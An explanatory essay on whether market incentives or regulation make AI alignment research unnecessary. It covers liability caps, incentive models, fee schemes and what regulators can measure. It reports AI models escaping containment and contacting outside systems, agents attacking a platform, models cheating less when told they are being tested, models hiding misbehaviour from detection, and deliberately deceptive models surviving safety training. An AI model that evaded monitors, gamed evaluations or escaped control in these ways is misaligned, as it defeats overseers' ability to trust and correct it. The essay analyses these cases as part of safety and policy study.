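# The objection that markets or regulation will make AI alignment research unnecessary

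## Why market prices leave out extinction

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend, including systems more capable than people. Many of the people who do it worry that such a system could pursue aims nobody intended and cause human extinction. Others object that nobody needs to work specially on alignment, because companies will make AI safe to protect their profits or governments will force them to.

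The market form of this objection assumes that a company will pay to prevent any disaster it could cause, because it would lose so much money if the disaster happened. This is roughly right for ordinary harm. If a product does $1 billion of damage and the courts make its maker pay all of it, the maker has as much reason to prevent the damage as the victims do. The assumption starts to fail once the damage exceeds what the company is worth.

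### The liability cap

Suppose a safety measure lowers the probability of a disaster by Δp. Write D for the damage the disaster would do and V for the total worth of the company that might cause it. Then:

- value of the measure to society = Δp × D
- value of the measure to the company = Δp × min(V, D)

min(V, D) is the smaller of V and D. The company cannot lose more than V, which is everything it has, so damage beyond V costs it nothing more.

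*AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (2026), by the software architect Ryan Baker, quotes a hypothetical from Dean Ball, a policy analyst now at OpenAI. An attacker uses a model released by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to do $5 trillion of damage. Ball put Anthropic's worth at $800 billion. A measure that lowered the chance of this attack by 0.1 percentage points would therefore be worth $5 billion to society in expectation, but only $0.8 billion to Anthropic. If the measure cost $2 billion, it would be worthwhile for society, but Anthropic's shareholders would be $1.2 billion worse off if the company paid for it.

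Ball concluded that companies have "little incentive" to avoid such harm. Baker thinks this understates their incentive. He sets the cap at $400 billion, because much of a company's value is goodwill that would vanish before claims reached the full amount, and gives the disaster a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening. Removing the risk is then worth $40 million to the company and $500 million to society. But early spending on safety reduces the risk most. On Baker's curve, where roughly every $20 million cuts the risk tenfold, the company would spend $13.3 million unprompted, more than a third of the $35.2 million society would want it to spend. The remaining risk would be around 1 in 46,000, about twelve times the 1 in 575,000 that society's preferred spending would leave. Baker chose the curve for illustration, and nobody has measured how fast safety spending lowers the risk from advanced AI.

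The cap also moves with the company's valuation. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put Anthropic at $965 billion in June, and by September Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that its coming stock market listing could value it at $2 trillion. At that valuation, the $2 billion measure would just pay for itself. Rising valuations therefore restore the incentive to prevent a disaster of a given size, but the damage from a disaster can exceed even the higher cap. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion. Above the cap, a company has no financial reason to make a disaster smaller. For example, a containment measure that cut the damage from $10 trillion to $5 trillion would save a company worth $800 billion nothing.

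### What changes when nobody survives

When a disaster leaves survivors, a legislature can respond to the cap by finding someone else to pay the remaining damages. Extinction leaves nobody to pay or be paid. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that no one could bring the lawsuit, and that killing a million people would already bankrupt the company responsible. US agencies value one life at about $10 million, so a million deaths come to $10 trillion. Eight billion deaths come to $80 quadrillion, 100,000 times Ball's figure for Anthropic. The US value is too high for the world as a whole, but dividing it by ten still leaves a ratio of 10,000.

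Prices normally reflect a danger because somebody expects to pay or collect money if it happens. An insurer that expects more house fires raises its premiums. No insurer expects to pay a claim after human extinction, so premiums don't reflect that risk, and an investor who correctly bet on extinction could not collect. Forecasts made for points have a similar problem. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reports that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 9% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100. The paper adds that this figure is probably too low, since a forecaster who wrongly predicts survival will not be around to lose the points.

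In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the economist and Australian government minister Andrew Leigh explains more broadly why markets undervalue survival. Most of the people with something to lose from extinction do not exist yet. They cannot vote, sue, buy insurance or pay anyone alive today to be careful, so market prices do not reflect what survival is worth to them. Survival is also a global public good. Every country gains when one country pays to lower the risk, so each can hope that another will pay. Leigh argues that technology makes this worse because a developer can sell dangerous capability and keep the profit, whereas a safeguard also protects rivals and later generations who pay nothing for it.

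Much of this also applies to governments, which matters to anyone who accepts the argument about companies but expects the state to act instead. A government that prevents a catastrophe has nothing visible to show voters. It also has to act on poor estimates of the risk. About 1 house in 300 has a fire each year, and fire brigades and insurers can use that figure to plan, but no such record exists for events that end a species.

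Leigh offers a framework but does not measure the gap. His point about the unborn persuades only people who think that possible future lives count, though the rest of his argument does not depend on it. His lecture also contains a partial counterexample, which shows that a risk can receive some investment even if it receives too little. The catastrophic risk from asteroids has fallen over recent decades because astronomers got better at detecting them. But asteroid detection did not reduce any industry's profits, and slowing a dangerous AI system would.

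### The owners would die too

Everyone who owns or runs an AI company would die along with everyone else, and this looks like a stronger reason for care than any court could supply. Katja Grace answers the point in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022). Her argument comes down to an inequality. Let p be the chance that a project causes extinction, q the chance that stopping the project would really prevent it, L the decision-maker's own loss and B what the decision-maker gains by carrying on. Stopping is in that person's interest only if

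p × q × L > B.

Grace gives the example of someone deciding whether to deploy the largest model so far, who thinks there is a 1% chance that it is the dangerous one. This person cares a lot about humanity's future, but less than ten times as much as about their career, and calling off the project would badly damage that career. The expected loss from deploying is therefore less than a tenth of a career. If stopping would end the career, L has to be more than 100 times B before stopping makes sense. If rivals would build the same thing nine times out of ten, q is 0.1 and L has to be more than 1,000 times B.

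Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that a developer who destroys the world loses his own life but does not feel the loss of eight billion others in proportion to their number.

The argument weakens as p rises and q approaches 1. If the risk is 20% and the person's choice is decisive, L needs to be only five times B to justify stopping, and most people value their lives at more than five times their careers. Grace also relies on the harm being decades away, so that today's decision-makers discount it. Some insiders now expect it much sooner. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, said publicly in September 2026 that he puts the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%, as Axios reported. Elon Musk has said around 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance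 of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Someone who believed these estimates and thought nobody else would build the system would have a selfish reason to stop, even without a law.

Growiec and Prettner suggest that they have not stopped because the few people who make the decision seem unusually willing to accept existential risk, and may feel that competitors or foreign powers force the gamble on them. Anthropic's position fits the second explanation and illustrates a low q. Bloomberg Government reported that in June 2026 the company suggested the world might benefit from a slowdown, provided that its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it.

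Another difficulty with p is that a 20% risk from AI overall can be divided into many small risks from individual models, and developers decide about one model at a time. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that systems at that time could not cause humanity to lose control, so a developer could accept a high overall figure and still think its next release safe. Developers also disagree about the risk. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, thinks an AI catastrophe is far less likely than a nuclear one. If ten companies can each build a dangerous system, the least worried company sets the pace, even though fear of death restrains the most worried.

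### How much society should be willing to spend

If the private incentive is too weak, it helps to know what the right amount would look like. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models a person who divides income between consumption and lowering a one-off risk of extinction. At the best division,

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here δ is the risk, s is the share of income spent on lowering it, and η is the percentage by which it falls when that spending rises by 1%. The value of the person's remaining life, counted in years of consumption, is v. Jones first uses cautious values of η = 0.01, δ = 1% and v = 180, the last of which follows from valuing a life at $10 million. The product of the three is 1.8%, so even these inputs justify spending nearly 2% of GDP on lowering the risk.

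Jones's full baseline assumes a 1% risk over ten years and that spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3% from COVID-19. The baseline gives no weight to future generations, and adding one generation the size of the present population raises the optimal spending to 29.5% of GDP.

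These numbers depend heavily on inputs that nobody knows well. Jones ran 10 million simulations with the inputs drawn at random, including risks anywhere from 0% to 2%. The optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was tiny or the spending did too little to lower it. At a baseline risk of 0.1%, for example, the optimal amount in the model is zero. So a critic who thinks either that the danger is remote or that alignment research does not work can accept the model and reject its main result. But the critic cannot easily object that the case depends on an unusual concern for the far future, since the people in the model care only about themselves.

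Growiec and Prettner ask how large an extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in order to have AI that does all valuable work better than people. They assume that such AI raises economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year and that the planner discounts the future at 3%. With a standard degree of risk aversion (a coefficient of 1.5), the planner goes ahead only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. With a coefficient of 1, the value of extra wealth falls more slowly as people get richer, and the planner accepts a risk of up to 45%. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on this coefficient, and Growiec and Prettner prefer the higher value because most empirical estimates support it.

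They also calculate that if stopping AI were impossible, the planner would give up as much as 87.5% of all consumption, every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction, even at the lower coefficient. This sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds because the economy grows by 30% a year, so losing seven-eighths of consumption would leave people about eight years behind where they would otherwise be.

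Both models leave open who would bear the cost. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) treats this cost as a division of computing power inside one AI lab, which starts with 50% in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. In the model, if customers give up 11.5% of their services during the dangerous period, mostly early on, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a lower starting estimate. Gan assumes these starting probabilities rather than estimating them, and also assumes that a regulator imposes the sacrifice.

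*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people and never examines what incentives the AI would have. If the objection is right, δ should be lower, and in Jones's model a low enough δ makes the answer zero.

### Attempts to create the missing price

Several proposals would make AI developers pay for risks that market prices leave out. Each requires a new law or a change in how courts apply existing law, and someone must quantify the harm or the risk. The proposals differ most in when developers would pay.

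| Scheme | Who pays | When | Does it reach extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The developer | After the harm, up to its worth | No |
| Shared liability | All frontier developers | After the harm, up to their joint worth | No |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer, then the insurer | Premiums before, claims after | No |
| Catastrophe bonds | The developer, then investors | Interest before, principal after | No |
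| Punitive damages for near misses | The developer | After a smaller disaster | Only if a near miss comes first |
| Fees based on risk | The developer | Before any harm | Yes |
| Tax on AI chips | Buyers of chips | Before any harm | Yes, but careful and careless buyers pay alike |

Strict liability makes a company pay for harm even if it took reasonable precautions. Tsalidis proposes it for the most powerful systems in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), and Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes the choice between strict liability and a rule based on fault as a core dispute. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, defends negligence, the fault-based rule, partly because it takes better account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to outsiders. The choice matters a good deal for harm that a company can afford to pay for,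 but neither rule raises V.

If frontier AI companies shared liability, the most that could be paid in damages would rise from the worth of one company to the combined worth of all of them. Under the proposal in Oxford Law Blogs, they would jointly cover whatever a bankrupt company could not pay, much as American insurers cover the policies of a failed insurer, so they would have a reason to watch one another. Five companies of the size Ball assumed would be worth $4 trillion together, which is less than the $5 trillion in damage from the attack in his example.

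LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI. Customers would then pay part of the cost of potential harm in advance, and insurers would have reason to charge careless customers more. But insurers base premiums on the claims they expect to pay, up to the policy limit. Since no one could file a claim after extinction, premiums would not reflect that risk.

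The prices of catastrophe bonds also leave out extinction, though the reason is less obvious. Investors put money into a trust in advance, earn interest on it and lose the principal if a specified disaster occurs. Because the trust already holds the money, the payout doesn't depend on an insurer staying solvent. Investors demand higher interest to cover disasters in which they would lose their principal and miss it. In an extinction they would lose everything whether or not they had bought the bond, so the interest rate does not reflect that risk.

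No one could sue after human extinction, so Weil proposes on AXRP that lawsuits over smaller disasters should also account for that risk. When an AI system causes a disaster that could have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk that the developer ran. The damages needed could be very large, however. Suppose a project has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. If extinction is valued at $80 quadrillion, the expected harm is $80 billion. If the project has a 1-in-100 chance of a near miss, the damages would have to be $8 trillion to reflect the full risk, which again runs into the liability cap. A company worth $800 billion could pay the right amount only if the chance of a near miss were at least 1 in 10. A developer might also learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of extinction. And if a system's first failure is catastrophic,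 there is no earlier accident to sue over.

Charges paid in advance avoid these problems. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government indemnify AI developers and charge them a fee that rises with the risk they pose. The indemnity would be worthless after an extinction, but the fee would give developers a reason to reduce the risk beforehand. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the risk in a survey. To encourage honesty, the survey's scoring method would reward answers that are more common than the respondents expected.

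The resulting price is unreliable because published estimates of the probability of catastrophe range from almost nothing to 99.99%. Geoffrey Hinton, who puts it at 10% to 20%, says in Axios that anyone who gives such a figure is making a wild guess. Because the stakes are so large, even a small error in the probability changes the price greatly. On the valuation above, a one-in-a-million risk would be priced at $80 billion and a 1% risk at $800 trillion, several times the world's annual economic output. At the probabilities many experts give, charging the full price would amount to a ban.

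In his closing paragraph, Jones suggests taxing AI chips to fund safety research. Such a tax doesn't require an estimate for each company, but it gives no company a reason to be more careful than the others. Gan also cites a result by Guerreiro and colleagues that taxes fall short when developers hold different beliefs about the risk.

Some lawyers who favour liability expect only modest results from it. An article in Lawfare argues that tort law, which lets people sue for harm, should play an important but subsidiary role, and that regulation by an agency would be the better choice if only one were possible. A working fee would still increase demand for alignment research, because a developer could lower its bill by making its systems safer and showing that it had done so. The developer and the agency that set the fee would both need a way to measure the change, which is a technical problem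 that a fee alone would not solve.

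## Which alignment work companies pay for

The liability cap weakens a company's reason to prevent the largest disasters, but AI companies still pay for a lot of alignment research. The market form of the objection rests on two claims: that companies will fix unsafe products because those products lose money, and that the same fixes will keep much more powerful systems safe.

### Safety that also pays

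The best evidence for the first claim is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that human raters prefer. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) notes that researchers first developed it as a safety technique and that it also made chatbots much more helpful. OpenAI trained GPT-4 this way in two rounds, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) reports that after the first round, a tester found that the model tried to satisfy every request. When the tester posed as an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. OpenAI could hardly have sold that version, so the second round served its commercial interests as well as public safety.

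Work like this is an "alignment windfall", meaning that a company expects it both to help align much more powerful AI in future and to raise profits within about a year. An "alignment tax" also helps with alignment but costs the company money over the same period. For a company that sells a research assistant to scientists, making answers easier to check is a windfall, because its customers stake their reputations on those answers. Training a model not to seek power is more likely to be a tax. Delaney and colleagues point out that an agent managing a supply chain is valuable because it plans and persists, tendencies that such training might suppress. Fines, bad publicity and recruits who prefer careful employers can turn a tax into a windfall.

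OpenAI has also paid for safety when the return was much less obvious. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes "great cost and delays" to research, and says the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

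A second pause, described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, lasted from September 20 to October 1. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network filtering and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI suspended training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models. It also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to its head of safety systems, quoted in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

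No law required any of this, so the pauses are evidence that a company will give up time and money for safety. But they followed public failures. Before July, OpenAI had not monitored all the training runs in which its models used tools. By late September it faced a Senate investigation, and its president was due at a White House meeting on AI. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that the company had closed its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to new subscribers, so it may have given up less than usual by pausing training.

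OpenAI did not seem to expect the market to reward it for slowing down alone. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a joint pause with rival companies, and OpenAI has promised to advocate for international approaches to deciding when to slow or stop development. Anthropic said in August that it had no need to slow down.

### Failures that customers do not see

Holden Karnofsky, in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, imagines how commercial success could give people false confidence. Companies use AI for customer service, and some of the systems give false information, offend people or explain how to break the law. The companies retrain the systems by recreating these situations, penalising bad answers and rewarding better ones. Complaints fall, and some people conclude that "the market takes care of it". Karnofsky disagrees, because the training has made the systems safer only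 as far as anyone can tell.

Later in the story, AI systems do scientific research and trade in financial markets. Some of them fake data or steal money, and the companies respond with the same kind of training. But the companies can only penalise misbehaviour they detect, so a system that steals only when nobody will find out would earn the same reward as one that never steals.

Suppose an AI agent misbehaves 100 times in 10,000 tasks and its developer catches 90 of the cases. One fix reduces the misbehaviour to 10 cases, of which the developer catches 9. Another fix makes the agent better at hiding its misbehaviour, so it still misbehaves 100 times but the developer catches only 9. Both fixes cut the reported cases from 90 to 9, so a customer who sees only the reports would pay the same for either.

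The market deals fairly well with chatbots that insult their users. Internet trolls got Microsoft's Tay to post abusive messages in 2016, and Microsoft took it down. Microsoft's reputation suffered when a later chatbot, Bing Chat, threatened users. Users can see this kind of failure and complain about it, and developers can quickly check whether a fix has worked. Guest and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's failure to prevent the Bing episode with existing techniques may even have been good. The episode did little harm and made more people aware of the alignment problem, whereas a fix that worked only on weak models could have given false reassurance about stronger ones.

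Market pressure is much less likely to fix a model that behaves well only when watched. Customers see a good product and the developer sees good test results, so neither has an obvious reason to pay for a search for hidden faults. Delaney and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen cars that produced less pollution in official tests than on the road. If the hidden behaviour appears only once a system is powerful enough to get away with it, customers cannot punish the company in time.

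Companies spend some money on the problem of hidden failures. OpenAI's monitoring checks a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators that examine the model's actions and written reasoning. Fortune (2026) notes that written reasoning does not always reveal a model's real goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning. But OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its agents had already caused trouble in public.

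An objector could reply that hidden failures will keep coming to light while they are still small, as several did in 2026, and that companies will learn from each one. This is possible, but a fall in incidents would not show that it was happening. In Karnofsky's story, one employee points to a chart of falling incidents, and another answers that the systems may be getting better at avoiding detection. To tell whether the systems were safer or only hiding their failures better, the company would need to understand what is happening inside the model, and its customers may never ask for that.

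### How far profit goes with ordinary harms

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how much safety profit-seeking companies would buy when failures do cost them money. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. They might be travel agencies, for instance, whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The firms lose reputation or pay fines when this happens, and the provider does not. The companies make their choices in this order:

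1. The provider chooses how much safety data to train its model on, n.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each firm chooses how much safety data of its own to add, k.
4. The firms choose how much to produce, and prices adjust until customers buy all of it.

A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β.

Here a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, b measures how much accidents add to that cost, and β measures how quickly extra data reduces them. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general data suits each firm less well than the firm's own data.

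Each firm has a target level of safety and adds whatever the provider has left undone. The target rises with the profit the firm gains from lower costs. Some of that profit comes from taking sales from rivals, which doesn't add to the industry's combined profit. Competing firms therefore aim for more safety than would maximise their combined profit. With five firms, moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β = 1, Tsoy's formulas give a target about 53% above that level. This is still about 3% below the level that would maximise market welfare (industry profit plus consumers' gains from the products). This measure leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, so the real shortfall would be larger.

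Competition does not always help. It also reduces the firms' profits, and in some cases this lowers total safety investment.

The provider has weaker incentives because its safety work benefits every firm, but it earns only the part of that benefit it can win through fees. Suppose the firms pay by subscription, the two sides have equal bargaining power and ρ is 0.5. As long as the firms are still adding their own data, the provider collects only a quarter as much data as would be best for the industry. The firms make up the difference separately, so the products end up just as safe but at a higher total cost. All the firms would gain if they jointly paid the provider to do more, but each negotiates its fee alone.

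Regulation can raise safety in this model. A minimum standard for the firms' products has no effect if they would have met it anyway, but a higher standard makes them invest more. Audits can force the provider to do more, and although the firms then do less, total investment never falls. Fines and subsidies also raise investment. Subsidies cost public money but can help correct the bargaining problem. If the rules are too strict, however, firms may stop using the AI model or the provider may leave the market. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, which would require reliable tests of how safe an AI model is.

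The model covers ordinary harms and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. In the model, accidents are frequent enough to be a running cost, and more data makes them steadily rarer. The model supports the claim that companies will pay to prevent bad advice or offensive output, but it cannot show that they would pay enough to prevent extinction.

### What companies have actually done

Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They also judged what commercial reasons a company would have for working on each topic.

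| Topic | Papers | Commercial reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | More helpful products |
| Interpretability (what happens inside a model) | 19 | Mostly indirect, such as ideas for better models |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | Fewer embarrassing failures, new uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Reputation and regulation |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Weak, and limits could make agents less valuable |
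| Honesty | 3 | More reliable products |
| Safety by design | 2 | Weak, since current products gain little |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Reputation and privacy law |
| Models built to misbehave, for study | 1 | Weak, and results could bring regulation or lawsuits |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | Mixed, since blame is hard to assign |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 | Wider use of risky models |

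The four largest topics account for 69 of the 80 papers, and most of them have clear commercial uses. The commercial uses of interpretability are less clear. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its values and history may explain this better than its commercial interests. They also point out that a company that has studied a danger in its own products may be easier to find negligent later. Liability could therefore discourage some of the research that would reveal hidden failures.

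The count has serious limits as evidence about incentives. It leaves out unpublished work, counts cheap and expensive papers equally, and missed some DeepMind research on interactions between AI systems. It is also old: it included no papers on control, but by August 2026 OpenAI required extensive monitoring, a form of control, whenever it trained its stronger models with tools. Delaney and colleagues had expected companies to take up control if outside researchers showed that it was promising. Public incidents also seem to have pushed OpenAI toward it.

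Delaney and colleagues cite research that bears on the objector's second claim. Researchers trained models to be deceptive and then applied safety techniques, and the models generally remained deceptive. Training that fixes the problems customers complain about may therefore leave hidden behaviour in place. But the researchers made the models deceptive on purpose, so the result does not show that ordinary training would produce deception.

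### When partial alignment makes things worse

Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley" in which alignment work makes a system safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for society. A developer holds back a very unsafe system because it would harm the developer itself. If the system is moderately safe, the developer expects to profit from releasing it, while the public bears most of the remaining risk.

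Suppose a company worth $800 billion could release an AI system that would earn it $20 billion in profit and benefit society as a whole by $100 billion. A disaster, however, would bankrupt the company and do $50 trillion of damage. The company gains in expectation from releasing the system if the chance of disaster is below 2.5%, but society gains only if it is below 0.2%. Alignment work that cuts the chance from 5% to 1% would lead the company to release a system it would otherwise have held back, leaving society $400 billion worse off in expectation. Cutting the chance to 0.1% would leave society $50 billion better off.

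Guest and colleagues propose licences that would let a regulator block a release while the risk to society was still too high, but they do not conclude that people should stop doing alignment research. OpenAI's decision to delay GPT-6.1 Astra depended on its own standard rather than a regulator's.

Costly safety methods may also spread unevenly. Without rules, cautious companies are more likely to adopt these methods, which may slow their development of new models. Less cautious companies could pull ahead, attract more investment and use their better models to speed up their research. New safety methods could then leave the companies that use them least with the most powerful systems.

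This argument assumes that caution slows a company more than it helps. That isn't always true, since customers may prefer reliable models and skilled researchers may prefer careful employers. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 and still had a leading model on sale by December. The argument is stronger for methods that bring no commercial benefit and take a large share of computing power. Rules that applied to every developer would remove most of the disadvantage. A voluntary agreement could do the same, but companies may find one hard to reach. TechSpot reports that the industry's calls for a slowdown already helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit.

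### How much outside research adds

A charity or government changes little by paying for work that a company would have done anyway. Suppose a funder spends $10 million on a method for making chatbots more reliable, and companies respond by spending $8 million less on similar work. The funder has added only $2 million of research, and the companies can spend the money they saved on making their models more powerful. Outside work that prevents small, visible failures could also reduce the pressure on companies to spend more on safety.

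Guest and colleagues therefore advise public funders to favour work that does much more to reduce large risks than to improve products. Delaney and colleagues expected three areas to remain neglected without outside support: models built to misbehave, interactions between AI systems, and safety by design. The British government was already putting £59 million into one safety-by-design approach, which aims to prove mathematically that a system's risk stays below a set limit.

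Outside research can still matter in areas that companies fund. It may produce a method years earlier than companies would, or publish what a company would have kept secret. It can also find a cheaper way to make a system safe, turning an alignment tax into a net benefit, so that even careless companies would want to adopt the method.

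## What regulation needs from technical research

If companies spend too little on the largest dangers, governments could force them to spend more. The objection about regulation assumes that governments will pass strict enough rules, that inspectors can enforce them, and that companies will then find ways to comply without anyone else working specially on alignment. AISafety.info, a public question-and-answer site on AI risk, replies that no one can enforce regulation until the necessary technical solutions exist. Whether this is true depends on what a rule requires inspectors to measure.

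| Rule | What an inspector must measure | Possible now? | Does enforcement need alignment research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Whether the plan is complete and the company follows it | Mostly, given access | Hardly |
| Pass a stated test | The score, and whether it predicts behaviour in real use | The score, yes; the prediction, only partly | Partly |
| Release only aligned systems | Whether a system does what people intend, even unobserved | No | Yes |
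| Build nothing above a given size | Computing power used in training | Partly | No |

### Plans and tests

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, regulates AI companies' safety plans. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws. An inspector can enforce such a law without knowing how to align an AI system, by reading documents, questioning staff and comparing what a company promised with what it did. Tax and workplace inspectors already work this way.

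It is harder to judge whether the plan is any good. The evaluation group METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers had only the report to work from, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR expects different terms in future. But reviewers who have only a company's report can find weak reasoning, not evidence that the company left out. A law could give them access to that evidence without any new research.

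In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes an even lighter duty. Developers would tell a government registry, in confidence, how they trained their most advanced models, what tests they ran and what risks they know of. They would not have to pass any test. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, so the government could quickly halt a model's use by suspending its registration. The main technical requirement is a way for customers to check a model's status, perhaps every time they use it.

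The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that a testing requirement can be enforced only to the extent that CAISI, the US government's testing agency, has the staff and tools to keep up with every major release. Because there are only about five leading labs, it adds, the government could run the tests itself, which might be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry.

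Money can solve the staffing problem, but not the problem of interpreting test scores. A model that writes working attack software in a test has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the ability or may not have tried. Tests of what a model tends to do are even less reliable, because it may behave better when it recognises the test. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute, published in December 2026, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being evaluated. A rule based on such tests could end up favouring models that recognise when they are being tested.

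Some evidence suggests that models not only consider the possibility that they are being tested but also act on it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that invited cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a line calling the task part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected its predecessor, which went from 57% to 53%. If a rule allowed cheating in at most 10% of runs, Fable 5.2 would pass or fail depending on that one line. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

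Anthropic reports that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity suggested that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company offers almost no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A regulator would need that estimate before it could rely on a passed test, and getting it requires research on what happens inside the model. Regulation therefore depends on technical research for tests like these, but much less for tests of ability that a model clearly passes or fails.

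### Aligned systems and size limits

To enforce a rule that allowed only aligned systems, an inspector would have to know how a system behaves when nobody is watching and in situations where nobody has tested it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) state in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that developers cannot yet guarantee that their agents will always behave as intended. They also found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they expected.

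Testing for known faults would not be enough, because training can change a model in unexpected ways. Hadfield mentions a model that researchers trained on examples of insecure code. It also began advising people who were unhappy with their spouses to hire a hitman. An inspector who checked only the code it wrote would have missed this advice.

A regulator with this rule could refuse every powerful system, which would amount to a ban, or accept weaker evidence, which would turn the rule into a test. To enforce the rule as written, the regulator would need a way to recognise an aligned system and companies would need a way to build one, so the reply is fully right in this case.

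A regulator can apply a size limit without determining what a system intends. SB 53 already defines a frontier model by size, as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a developer would need about 29,000 chips to reach that threshold in 100 days. A site that large is hard to hide, but an inspector would have to tell whether its chips were training a model or serving customers. A developer could also spread the training over many sites.

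Size is also an imperfect guide to danger. If better methods let developers build an equally dangerous model with 10²⁴ operations, the limit would have to fall a hundredfold. About 290 chips could then exceed it in 100 days, and they would be much harder for inspectors to detect. Enforcing a size limit therefore takes technical work that gets harder over time, though none of it involves solving alignment.

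### Two kinds of technical work

The phrase "technical solutions" covers both ways of checking AI systems and ways of making them safe. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) defines technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI. The paper distinguishes this work from alignment research because this work does not aim to make AI systems safer directly. Its open problems include verifying where chips are, what they are computing and whether a developer's claims about its training data are true.

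They add that solving all of these problems would not be enough to govern AI well, and that some solutions would carry their own dangers. For example, hardware that monitors chips could expose a secret training run, but a government could also use it to spy on people doing legitimate work.

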